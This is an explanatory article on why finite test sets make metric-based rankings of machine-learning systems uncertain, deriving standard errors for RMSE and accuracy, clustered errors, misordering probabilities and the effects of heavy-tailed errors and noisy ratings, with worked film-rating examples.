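# How finite test sets make metric-based rankings of machine-learning systems unreliable

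## Why does a ranking depend on which test examples were drawn?

Researchers rank machine-learning systems by their average scores on the same set of examples, called the test set. Developers may use the rest of the data, the training set, in any way that improves their system, but they keep the test set aside until the end. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes this split as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. A test set that many developers share is a benchmark, and the published list of scores is a leaderboard. Each example in the test set is a test item, such as a film rating to predict, a question to answer or an image to label.

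Many test sets are small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists several that developers use for large language models (LLMs). CUAD, a test of reading contracts, has 510 documents, which cost an estimated $2 million to label. FrontierMath has around 300 mathematics problems, MLE-Bench has 75 data-science competitions, and AIME, a widely used set of competition problems, has 15. If the people who built these tests had picked other contracts and problems, every system would have received a somewhat different score, and some pairs of systems would have changed places in the ranking.

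### Three metrics and five ratings

A metric turns a system's answers into one number. Accuracy is the share of items that the system gets right, so higher is better. It suits tasks where an answer is either correct or not. Where the answer is a quantity, such as a rating from one to five stars, testers measure the size of each miss instead. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average miss, ignoring its direction. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared miss:

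RMSE = √[ (1/n) × Σ (prediction − rating)² ]

Here n is the number of test items, and Σ means a sum over all of them. Lower values are better for both RMSE and MAE. RMSE squares each miss, so a two-star miss adds as much to its sum as four one-star misses, compared with two in MAE. *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) advises testers to pick the metric that best fits the system's practical use.

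Take two made-up rating predictors, A and B, and five films that a viewer has rated.

| Film | Viewer's rating | A predicts | A's squared error | B predicts | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.00 | 3.0 | 1.00 |

A's squared errors add up to 1.75, which gives an average of 0.35 over the five examples and an RMSE of 0.592. B's add up to 2.50, which gives an average of 0.50 and an RMSE of 0.707. A therefore ranks first, and MAE gives the same order, with 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B.

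The ranking reverses if a sixth film, which the viewer gave two stars, replaces film 5 in the test set, even though neither predictor changes. A predicts 3.5 for the new film and B predicts 3.0, so their squared errors are 2.25 and 1.00. A's sum of squared errors rises to 4.00 and its RMSE to 0.894, while B's RMSE stays at 0.707. B now leads by a wider margin than A did before. The MAE ranking also reverses, with A at 0.8 and B at 0.6.

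### True scores and observed scores

Suppose these six films are all the films in the world. Each predictor then has a true score, which is its score on the whole population of items. A's true score is 0.816 and B's is 0.764, so B is the better predictor. But a tester who can collect only five ratings gets an observed score, which depends on which film the test leaves out.

| Film left out | A's RMSE | B's RMSE | First place |
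|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.866 | 0.837 | B |
| 2 | 0.775 | 0.806 | A |
| 3 | 0.866 | 0.707 | B |
| 4 | 0.866 | 0.806 | B |
| 5 | 0.894 | 0.707 | B |
| 6 | 0.592 | 0.707 | A |

The six numbers in A's column are its sampling distribution, meaning the scores that one system would get over all possible test sets of a given size. Their standard deviation, about 0.10, is the standard error of A's score, and B's standard error is about 0.06. Two of the six possible tests produce a misordering, which means they rank A first although B has the better true score. If every film is equally likely to be the missing one, the probability of a misordering is one in three.

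Outside a toy world nobody can list all the possible tests. A tester has one test set and one score per system, and has to estimate the standard error from the spread of results within that set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for any score that is a plain average: divide the variance of the per-item scores by n and take the square root. For an accuracy of p this becomes √(p(1 − p)/n). (RMSE, as the root of an average, needs one step more.)

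Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which system A gets 50 right and system B gets 52. The standard error of A's count is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 5 questions. A's count could easily change by more than two on another 100 questions of the same kind, so B's two-question lead is very weak evidence that B is better. This is true even if each system always gives the same answer when a question is repeated.

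Testers often report the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, which runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed score to 1.96 above it. For A that is about 40% to 60%. The 95% means that if testers drew many test sets and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true score. Bowyer and colleagues note that people commonly misread it as a 95% probability that the true score lies inside the one interval they computed.

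The factor 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, by which the sampling distribution of an average approaches a bell curve as the number of items grows. The approximation is poor on small tests. In simulations with 100 items, Bowyer and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a system answers every item correctly, as may well happen on a very short test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. They recommend other intervals for such cases, including the Wilson score interval, which is available in standard software.

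### The assumption of a larger population

The standard error, the confidence interval and the notion of a true score all assume that the test items are a sample from something larger. Miller states this assumption explicitly, treating the questions as a random draw from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. A score on particular questions is then evidence about the skill they are meant to measure. Williams makes the same point in terms of experimental design. The systems are a fixed factor, because the experimenter is interested in exactly these systems, while the test set is a random factor, because it is one of many possible draws and the experimenter hopes to generalize beyond it.

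Language researchers had this argument half a century ago. Psychologists who timed people's reactions to words used to treat the participants as a sample but the words as fixed. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) recounts Herbert Clark's 1973 objection that words and sentences have idiosyncrasies just as participants do. Clark's paper helped move the field toward demanding evidence that a result held beyond the specific words in the experiment.

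The usual formulas also assume that test items are drawn independently, which is not true of many tests. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a system that misreads one passage is likely to miss several questions. When Miller accounted for this grouping in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

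### The objection that a benchmark is a fixed list

A skeptic can object to treating the test examples as a random sample, because a benchmark is a list of items, and once a system has answered all of them, its average on that list has no sampling error. This is correct for the list itself. *CleanScore* (2026), a proposal for auditing benchmarks, states that when auditors check every item, there is no item-sampling uncertainty about the benchmark's own mean, although randomness in the model's outputs may remain.

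The disagreement comes down to one symbol in a formula. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a paper on shortening benchmarks, treats the full benchmark of N items as the population. If a tester scores a random subset of k items, the standard error of the average is the standard deviation of the scores over all N items multiplied by

√[ (N − k) / (k(N − 1)) ]

With five films out of six, the factor is 0.2. With all six it is zero, which is the skeptic's case. But if N is far larger than k, the factor approaches 1/√k, or 0.45 for five films, and using all six films does not reduce it to zero. Both sides can use the same arithmetic while disagreeing about what N counts.

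Most people who consult a ranking want to know how systems will perform on far more examples than the test set contains. A law firm that buys a contract-reading system will use it on its own clients' contracts, and cares about the 510 contracts in CUAD only as a guide to those. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the two estimates were similar, but the confidence intervals for generalized accuracy were wider because they account for the selection of the questions. Some pairs of language models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy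 but not in generalized accuracy, which makes their ranking reliable for the benchmark questions but doubtful for any others.

Designers of psychological tests also have to choose between treating items as fixed and treating them as a sample. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026), a survey of 889 datasets, computes reliability with the items held fixed and warns that this may be optimistic. Treating the items as a sample from a content domain can only lower the reliability coefficient or leave it unchanged. The survey also cites reanalyses of randomized trials in which the extra uncertainty from sampling items was large enough to change the conclusions.

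The skeptic is right in some cases. Wang gives the example of a driving-knowledge test whose questions the authorities have published. A learner who knows the answers to those questions will pass, however they would have done on others. Another example is a short list of important open problems, such as P versus NP, because someone who wants those problems solved is not using them to estimate anything. *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* (Berk and Freedman, 2001) describes a similar case from social research. If the staff of a shelter ask how many current residents want restraining orders, in order to plan for those residents, the count is the answer and needs no standard error, but it gives them no information about next year's residents.

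The exception for open problems does not cover every small, difficult benchmark. Developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, often use fewer than 1,000 items and sometimes fewer than 100. Wang suspects that they accept this because nobody can solve such tasks by guessing. One success on a famous open problem is very informative. But once systems solve a fair share of a benchmark's items, their scores depend on which items were chosen, just as they do on an easier test, and the ordinary statistical standard applies again.

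### Whether the population exists

Another criticism accepts that users care about items outside the test set but doubts that the formulas can generalize to them, because the questions in a typical benchmark were not drawn at random from any larger set. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues argue in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that test prompts are generally not a random sample from a real-world distribution of interest, and that the distribution of interest changes with the use. Berk and Freedman write that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary", criticizing researchers who define their population as whatever the data could have been a random sample of.

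Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, go further and argue that in social settings no true distribution generates the data. They keep most of the mathematics but replace the abstract distribution with a finite population of actual cases, past and future. They then count the share of possible samples on which the error is far from the error on the whole population. The six-film example also relies on counting. Two of the six tests put A first, and that count gives a probability only if the six tests are assumed to be equally likely.

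The criticism is a good reason to interpret a standard error narrowly. A standard error measures how much a score would vary if the test-makers had chosen a different but equally good set of items of the same kind. It does not cover the error that arises when the items differ systematically from the cases a user will meet, and no formula based on the test items alone can estimate that error. But the criticism does not justify reading a leaderboard without error bars, because if the items represent no wider population, the ranking is not evidence about cases outside the test either.

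### Four sources of variation

A score could have come out differently for four reasons. First, another selection of test items would have contained different easy and hard cases. Second, the reference answers can vary (label noise), as when a viewer gives the same film three stars on Monday and four on Friday. Third, the system's own answers can vary when a tester runs it again on the same item (output noise). Fourth, training involves randomness, such as different starting weights, so training the same design twice produces two somewhat different systems.

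When a result has several sources of variation, even its sample size is ambiguous. In a comment reproduced in *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025), Ted Sanders of OpenAI mentions a GPQA-Diamond result with 3 topics, 150 questions, 10 answers per question and one trained model, and any of these numbers could be taken as the sample size. The effect of the choice of test examples is easy to miss because repeating the experiment on the same test does not reveal it. The statistician Andrew Gelman recommends rerunning a model from different starting points, but only to get an approximate lower bound on one part of the uncertainty. He says in the same piece that getting more than that requires modeling how the data were collected.

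## How fast does the uncertainty in RMSE shrink as the test set grows?

The standard error of RMSE shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, like that of a plain average such as accuracy, but it also depends on how often the system makes very large errors. Deriving it takes a few more steps than for a plain average because RMSE is the square root of an average.

### From squared errors to RMSE

Let e be a system's error on one test item, its prediction minus the reference value. Suppose the n test items are independent draws from the population. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the n values of e², and RMSE is its square root.

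Start with the variance of the MSE, variance being the square of the standard deviation. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the sum of the n squared errors has a variance of n × Var(e²), where Var(e²) is the variance of e² across the population. Dividing a sum by n divides its variance by n²:

Var(MSE) = n × Var(e²) / n² = Var(e²) / n

The standard error of the MSE is the square root of this, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Nicholls (2014), in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1*, gives a historical example of people missing the square root: the Trial of the Pyx, a test of the English king's coins that dates back to 1282. The Royal Mint assumed that the variation in the coins' total weight grew in proportion to the number of coins, but it grows only with the square root of that number. The tolerance was therefore too wide,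 and a dishonest minter who knew some mathematics could profit.

The next quantity to work out is Var(e²). It depends on the kurtosis of the errors, written κ, which measures how heavy the tails of their distribution are:

κ = (average of e⁴) / (average of e²)²

Normally distributed errors have a kurtosis of 3, however wide the bell curve is. (The usual definition measures each error from the average error, which gives the same kurtosis if the errors average zero.) A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so Var(e²) is the average of e⁴ minus MSE². By the definition of κ, this equals (κ − 1) × MSE², so the standard error of the MSE is MSE × √[(κ − 1)/n].

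Only the square root remains. Over a short stretch the square-root curve is almost a straight line, with slope 1/(2 × RMSE), so a 2% change in the MSE changes the RMSE by about 1%. Multiplying the standard error of the MSE by this slope gives

SE(RMSE) ≈ RMSE × √[ (κ − 1) / (4n) ]

For normal errors, this becomes RMSE/√(2n). Ahn and Fessler (2003), in *Standard Errors of Mean, Variance, and Standard Deviation Estimators*, derive nearly the same expression for a standard deviation. Their expression has n − 1 in place of n because a standard deviation measures spread around a mean estimated from the same data.

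The straight-line approximation works fairly well even for the two made-up predictors and their six films. Each test draws five of the six films, so a factor of 0.2 replaces 1/√n, and the approximation gives standard errors of 0.095 for A and 0.056 for B. The exact values, calculated from all six possible tests, are 0.104 and 0.056.

### Four times the data for half the uncertainty

The table gives the standard error of RMSE as a percentage of the RMSE, for normal errors and for errors with much heavier tails. The last column gives the standard error of an accuracy of 50%, in percentage points. The largest test set, with 1.4 million items, is about the size of the one used in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings.

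| Test items | RMSE, κ = 3 | RMSE, κ = 30 | Accuracy of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1% | 27% | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 8.5% | 1.6 points |
| 10,000 | 0.71% | 2.7% | 0.50 points |
| 1.4 million | 0.06% | 0.23% | 0.04 points |

Halving any of these numbers takes four times the data, and one more correct decimal place takes a hundred times. The first few hundred items therefore reduce the uncertainty most. With normal errors, going from 100 items to 1,000 cuts the relative error by almost five percentage points, while the next 9,000 items cut it by only 1.5.

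The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n), so it shrinks at the same rate. As Nicholls points out, this is why a poll of 1,000 voters has a margin of error of about three points (1.96 standard errors at p = 0.5 come to 3.1 points). Unlike the formula for RMSE, this one doesn't depend on kurtosis, because each item scores either 0 or 1. The average score therefore determines the spread, and no single item can contribute more than 1/n to the average. The formula no longer holds when items can earn partial credit. Miller found that the technical report on Llama 3, a family of language models, used it for fractional scores too, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

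One defect of the approximate formula for RMSE on small test sets is that it produces symmetric intervals, although RMSE cannot fall below zero. Nicholls gives the example of a chemistry program with an RMSE of 2.0 kcal/mol (kilocalories per mole, a unit of energy) on 50 data points. The formula gives a standard error of 0.20 and a 95% interval from 1.61 to 2.39. Using the chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared normal variables, Nicholls gets an interval from 1.67 to 2.46. With eight data points, the chi-squared interval runs from 1.26 to 3.58, extending more than twice as far above the observed value as below it.

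RMSE is also biased: averaged over many small tests, it comes out slightly below its true value. The square-root curve gets flatter as it rises, so an MSE that is too low by some amount lowers the RMSE more than an MSE that is too high by the same amount raises it. For normal errors, the bias is a fraction of about 1/(4n) of the true value, or 2.5% with ten items. Zhu (2022), in *Statistical parameters for assessing environmental model performance related to sample size*, observed this effect in algorithms that use the ocean's color to estimate how much light seawater absorbs. Zhu drew 400 random subsets of each size from the available observations. The average RMSE rose with subset size until about 20 to 50 observations and then leveled off, while the average MAE stayed flat.

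Zhu recommends RMSE/√n as a measure of a model's uncertainty. That expression is the standard error of the average signed error, so it is the wrong error bar for an RMSE. It is too large by a factor of √2 if the errors are normal, and too small if their kurtosis is above 5.

### A few large errors can decide the score

For a test set of any size, errors with a kurtosis of 30 make the standard error of RMSE 3.8 times as large as normally distributed errors do. A tester would need 14.5 times as many items to bring it down to the same level.

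An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a system misses by 1 unit on 99% of items and by 10 units on the remaining 1%, which gives a kurtosis of 25.5. A test of 1,000 items will contain about ten large errors. Their squares add up to 1,000 and the squares of the other errors add up to 990, so ten items contribute about half of the total, and the RMSE is 1.41. Another draw of 1,000 items could easily contain seven or thirteen large errors, which would give an RMSE of 1.30 or 1.51. The ordinary items hardly affect the uncertainty, because they contribute almost the same amount in every draw.

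Pernot, Huang and Savin (2020), in *Impact of non-normal error distributions on the benchmarking and ranking*, compared methods for predicting a molecule's atomization energy, the energy needed to break it into separate atoms. The test set had 6,211 molecules, with reference values from a more accurate and more computationally demanding calculation. Two of the methods, HF and MP2, are conventional approximations from quantum chemistry. The other two, CM-L2 and SLATM-L2, are machine-learning models trained on 1,000 other molecules.

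Pernot and colleagues estimated the standard errors with the bootstrap, which needs no formula. It draws 6,211 molecules at random from the test set, allowing repeats, computes the RMSE, and repeats the process many times. The standard deviation of these RMSEs estimates the standard error. The last column below comes from putting their kurtosis values into the formula.

| Method | RMSE (kcal/mol) | Kurtosis | Standard error, bootstrap | Standard error, formula |
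|---|---|---|---|---|
| HF | 3.13 | 5.1 | 0.04 | 0.040 |
| MP2 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| CM-L2 | 13.2 | 4.3 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| SLATM-L2 | 2.44 | 29 | 0.08 | 0.082 |

The formula agrees with the bootstrap to the reported precision. For SLATM-L2, the version that assumes normal errors would have given an uncertainty of 0.022, about a quarter of the correct value. The 6,211 molecules determine this model's RMSE only as precisely as about 440 would if its errors were normal.

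The heavy tail also affects which method looks best. SLATM-L2 is slightly better than MP2 by MAE (1.26 against 1.31) but much worse by RMSE. It was within 1 kcal/mol of the reference for 65% of the molecules, compared with 46% for MP2, but its worst errors were much larger. Pernot and colleagues identified 350 outliers, under 6% of the test set. Removing them lowers SLATM-L2's RMSE from 2.44 to 1.20, so they account for roughly three quarters of its total squared error.

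Hydrologists have a similar problem with models of river flow. *The abuse of popular performance metrics in hydrologic modeling* finds substantial sampling uncertainty in two standard scores, the NSE and the KGE, across a large sample of catchments. The squared errors have heavy tails, so a few data points can strongly influence a score even when the record is long.

### When the error bar itself is unreliable

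The formula and the bootstrap agree in the chemistry example partly because both use the same observed errors. If the test set misses the rare large errors, both will be wrong. In the invented example, 37% of tests with 100 items would contain no 10-unit error. Such a test gives an RMSE of exactly 1.00, and so does every resampling of its items. Both estimates of the standard error are therefore zero, although the true RMSE is 1.41.

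Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, measured how often this kind of failure occurs. For each simulation setting, he generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 5,000 points each and computed 95% bootstrap intervals for statistics based on mean squares. One set of simulations used Student's t-distribution, which resembles the bell curve but has heavier tails, especially when a parameter called the degrees of freedom is small. The intervals became unreliable below about six degrees of freedom. At 2.1, the lowest value simulated, they contained the true value only about 65% of the time.

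A t-distribution with four or fewer degrees of freedom has infinite kurtosis, and the 1/√n law no longer holds. For example, at three degrees of freedom the uncertainty in the MSE shrinks only as 1/∛n, so halving it takes eight times the data.

Real errors can come close to this. When Pernot fitted curves to the squared errors in nine published datasets from chemistry and materials science, six of the fits had fewer than four degrees of freedom. A fit to a few thousand errors is weak evidence about rarer ones, but in a later collection of 33 materials datasets, more than five out of six also had tails heavy enough to cast doubt on the intervals. Faber (1999), in *Estimating the uncertainty in estimates of root mean square error of prediction*, found in a small simulation that the MSE approximately follows the chi-squared distribution, provided that testers first remove extreme outliers. Removing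 them makes the error bar more trustworthy, but the score then leaves out cases that users of the system will still meet.

Film ratings are less of a problem. If both ratings and predictions stay between one and five stars, no error can exceed four stars. The average of e⁴ is then at most 16 times the average of e², so the kurtosis cannot exceed 16/MSE. For a system with an RMSE of 0.9 stars, that limit is about 20.

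### Only independent items count toward n

The derivation added up variances, which is correct only if the test items are independent. For tests such as DROP, whose items come in related groups, or clusters, Miller adapts a method from the social sciences. Let s be the score on one question and s̄ the average over all questions. The clustered standard error is

SE(clustered) = √[ SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ]

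where SE is the ordinary standard error and the sum runs over all pairs of different questions i and j in the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. If a system tends to get both questions of a pair right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores within a cluster are unrelated, the products cancel out on average and the ordinary standard error remains. In the extreme case where all the scores within a cluster are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation.

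Miller computed both versions for Anthropic's models on DROP and RACE-H, which test reading comprehension, and on MGSM, which consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE ÷ ordinary SE | Equivalent independent questions |
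|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

RACE-H has only about a third as many questions as DROP, but its effective sample size (the number of independent questions that would measure accuracy equally precisely) is nearly three times as large. This is because its questions are spread over more passages, with only three or four on each.

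For clusters of equal size m, the variance of the average score increases by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two scores in the same cluster. MGSM's standard-error ratio of 1.88 implies a correlation of about 0.28 between a model's scores on the same problem in two languages. Translating the 250 problems into more languages could reduce the standard error from 1.62 points to no less than about 1.4. Reducing it further would require new problems.

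The same correction works for RMSE, with e² as the score s. The tester computes the clustered standard error of the MSE and divides it by 2 × RMSE. Film ratings are more complicated because each rating belongs to both a viewer and a film. Clustering by viewer still treats two viewers' ratings of the same film as independent, but a film that is hard to predict may produce large errors for both.

### Ratings as distributions

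In *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error*, Jasberg and Sizov (2017) model label noise by treating each rating as a draw from its own normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They calculate how much the RMSE would vary if the same people rated the same films again.

Let Δ be the difference between the mean rating μ and the system's prediction. The squared error on that item then has an average of σ² + Δ² and a variance of 2σ⁴ + 4σ²Δ². Averaging over n items and applying the same straight-line approximation to the square root gives

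Var(RMSE) ≈ Σ(σ⁴ + 2σ²Δ²) / [ 2n × Σ(σ² + Δ²) ]

with both sums running over the n items. Jasberg and Sizov tested the approximation against simulations with 50 to 2,500 ratings, and the simulated variances were within about 2% of it. The formula also saves a great deal of computing. Simulating the RMSE of one simple recommender system on 2.8 million Netflix ratings took them about 35 hours.

This variance falls as 1/n, although Jasberg and Sizov mistakenly comment that it scales with 1/n² and that precision therefore improves very quickly at first. Each sum in their formula has n terms, so both sums grow in proportion to n and their ratio stays roughly constant, which leaves the factor 1/(2n). Going from 1,000 ratings to 10,000 therefore cuts the standard error by a factor of about 3.2, whereas 1/n² scaling would cut it by a factor of ten.

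A special case confirms the correction. Suppose that every prediction equals the mean rating, so that Δ is always zero, and that every σ is 1. The formula then gives a variance of 1/(2n), the same as the earlier result for normal errors. Jasberg and Sizov (2017) also derive the exact variance for this case in *Assessment of Prediction Techniques*. With 100 ratings, the exact standard error is 0.0706, and the formula gives 0.0707. The RMSE is close to 1 here even though no system could predict better, because the ratings are noisy. A larger test set does not lower this minimum.

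Their variance covers fewer sources of uncertainty than the standard error derived from Var(e²)/n. They hold the viewers and films fixed and redraw only the ratings, whereas a new test set would contain new viewers, films and ratings. Var(e²) covers all three, since it equals the average of 2σ⁴ + 4σ²Δ² plus the variance of σ² + Δ² across items. For example, if every σ is 0.6 stars and Δ is normally distributed across items with mean zero and standard deviation 0.8, the RMSE is 1.0. With 10,000 ratings, the standard error is then 0.0054 if only the ratings change and 0.0071 if the items change too. The larger number already includes the smaller one, so adding the two would count the noise in the ratings twice.

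## How likely are two systems to be put in the wrong order?

A test is likely to put two systems in the wrong order when the true gap between them is small compared with the uncertainty in their scores. The probability is easiest to calculate when the two scores vary independently, as they do when each system answers its own random set of items. On most leaderboards every system answers the same items, so the scores tend to rise and fall together, and misorderings are usually rarer than they would be if the scores were independent.

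### Two overlapping bell curves

Suppose system 1 is better than system 2, meaning that its true RMSE is lower, and call the difference between their true scores the gap. System 1's observed scores form a bell curve around its true score, with standard error s₁. System 2's form another bell curve a little to the right, with standard error s₂. Each test draws one score at random from each curve, and the systems are misordered if system 1's score is higher.

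To find out how often that happens, subtract system 1's observed score from system 2's. On average, the difference equals the gap. Its variance is s₁² + s₂², because the variances of independent quantities add up in a difference just as they do in a sum. The difference also follows a bell curve, and a misordering means that it falls below zero:

P(misordering) = Φ( −gap / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below z. The probability is 50% if the gap is zero, 16% if the gap equals one standard error of the difference, 2.3% for two standard errors and 0.13% for three. The formula also works for accuracy and other averages.

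Suppose two rating predictors have true RMSEs of 0.90 and 0.95 stars. If their errors are normal, the standard error of each measured RMSE is RMSE/√(2n), so the standard error of the difference is 0.925/√n. The last column of the table shows the effect of heavy-tailed errors with a kurtosis of 30.

| Test items | Standard error of the difference | Misordering, κ = 3 | Misordering, κ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
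| 100 | 0.093 | 29% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 0.029 | 4.4% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 0.009 | 1 in 30 million | 8% |

With 1,000 items and normal errors, the two curves share about 23% of their area, but the probability of a misordering is only 4.4%. The probability is smaller than the overlap because a poor score for system 1 reverses the order only if system 2 scores higher in the same test.

The formula is rough for very small tests. Suppose the made-up predictors A and B each get their own random test of five of the six films. Nine of the 36 equally likely pairs of tests put A first, so the exact probability of a misordering is 25%, while the formula gives 33%.

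The calculation also requires the true gap, which a tester does not know. Using the observed gap instead gives a one-sided p-value, which is the probability that two equally good systems would produce a lead at least this large in the same direction. The probability that the ranking is wrong is different, because it also depends on how plausible gaps of different sizes were before the test. According to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings of statistics, one-sided p-values can give a lower bound on such probabilities under common statistical models.

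### Why overlapping intervals do not mean a tie

People often call two systems tied if their 95% confidence intervals overlap. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* describes the same habit among biologists and calls it incorrect. Statisticians have studied this method for decades. Schenker and Gentleman (2001) compared it with the standard significance test in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*.

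Under the standard test, a difference between two systems is significant at the 5% level if the observed gap is larger than 1.96 standard errors of the difference, or 1.96 × √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are the two systems' standard errors. Their separate 95% confidence intervals stop overlapping only when the gap is larger than 1.96 × (s₁ + s₂). If both standard errors equal s, the gap must be larger than 3.92s for the intervals not to overlap. The standard error of the difference is then 1.41s, so the gap must exceed 2.77 standard errors of the difference, compared with 1.96 for the standard test.

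Suppose the two rating predictors score 0.90 and 0.95 on separate tests of 1,500 items each. Their intervals, 0.868 to 0.932 and 0.916 to 0.984, overlap, but the gap between the scores is 2.09 standard errors of the difference, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.036. With the same scores, the difference becomes significant at about 1,300 items per test, while the intervals do not separate until about 2,600, so the overlap rule requires about twice as much data.

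The rule is less strict when one score is much more precise than the other. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* gives the example of the intervals 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, which overlap even though the difference has a p-value of 0.03. According to the guide, the p-value for two independent scores is below 0.05 if their intervals do not overlap, and above 0.05 if one interval contains the other system's score. In all other cases, the tester has to calculate the difference.

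MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013), in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, simulated the rule for ecologists who compare the number of species in different habitats. They repeatedly drew two samples from the same population and checked whether the intervals overlapped. A failure to overlap would falsely suggest a difference. In a typical setting, this happened in only 0.54% of 10,000 trials with 95% intervals and in 4.6% with 84% intervals, which is close to the usual 5% error rate. Readers can therefore compare scores by eye on a chart with 84% intervals, provided that the scores are independent and about equally precise.

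Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, uses confidence intervals to compute each model's "rank spread", the range from its best to its worst possible rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is even more cautious than checking whether their intervals overlap, because a third model with a wide interval can produce a tie between two models whose own intervals do not touch. For example, if three models have intervals of 10 to 12, 5 to 7 and 4 to 13, the first model's rank spread is 1–2 and the second's is 2–3, so Arena counts those two as tied.

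A proper test of the difference cannot establish that the systems are equal either. With 100 items, the two rating predictors would typically have intervals of about 0.78 to 1.02 and 0.82 to 1.08, and most tests would find no significant difference. One predictor is still better by 0.05 stars, but 100 items are too few to show this reliably.

### A simulation with noisy ratings

A ranking can change even when the test items stay the same, because people rate inconsistently. For *Probabilistic Perspectives on Collecting Human Uncertainty in Predictive Data Mining*, Jasberg and Sizov (2017) had 67 people rate five film trailers five times each. Only 35% of them rated consistently. When they compared three simple recommender systems, they got three different rankings, depending on which round of ratings they used. *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* explains that one of the systems predicted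 that people would repeat their first rating. It was certain to win the first round, because its predictions were the ratings themselves, but it moved between second and last place in the others.

Jasberg and Sizov applied the misordering formula to simulated data to find out how many ratings a reliable ranking needs. On a five-star scale, they varied Δ, the distance between the mean rating and the system's prediction, from 0 to 4, and the variance σ² of each rating from 0.16 to 3.86. They always made one system 10% better than the other, because the Netflix Prize required a 10% improvement. They counted two systems as distinguishable if the probability of a misordering was below 5%, which takes a gap of 1.645 standard errors of the difference.

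With 50 ratings, they could not distinguish any pair of systems. With 100, they could distinguish only poor systems, whose predictions were more than 3.2 stars from the mean rating. They needed at least 2,500 ratings to distinguish good systems, those with a Δ below 1. They concluded that as systems get better, a larger improvement of one over another is needed for a test to detect it.

Their formula for the average RMSE, √(σ² + Δ²), explains why. The noise in the ratings, σ², is the same for both systems and does not shrink as they improve. A 10% difference in Δ changes the RMSE by almost 10% when Δ is large, but makes little difference when Δ is small, because most of the RMSE then comes from the noise. With average noise, the gap between the two systems' RMSEs is about 85% smaller at a Δ of 1 than at a Δ of 4, while the standard error is only about 10% smaller.

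This explanation assumes that the 10% refers to Δ. Jasberg and Sizov describe it as a difference in average RMSE, but their results mostly fit a difference in Δ. The following check, which is not from their paper, uses their formulas, with noise spread evenly over their range of σ², to calculate how many ratings reduce the probability of a misordering to 5%. In the last column, the worse system stays the same and the better one has an RMSE 10% lower.

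| Δ of the two systems | Their RMSEs | Ratings needed, Δ 10% lower | Ratings needed, RMSE 10% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 and 3.6 | 4.24 and 3.87 | 74 | 58 |
| 2.0 and 1.8 | 2.45 and 2.29 | 370 | 160 |
| 1.0 and 0.9 | 1.73 and 1.68 | 2,600 | 265 |
| 0.5 and 0.45 | 1.50 and 1.49 | 29,000 | not possible |

The figure of 2,500 ratings for good systems is for a 10% difference in Δ. A 10% difference in RMSE never needs more than about 300 ratings. Such a difference is impossible in the last row because the better system would need an RMSE of 1.35, and noise alone produces 1.42.

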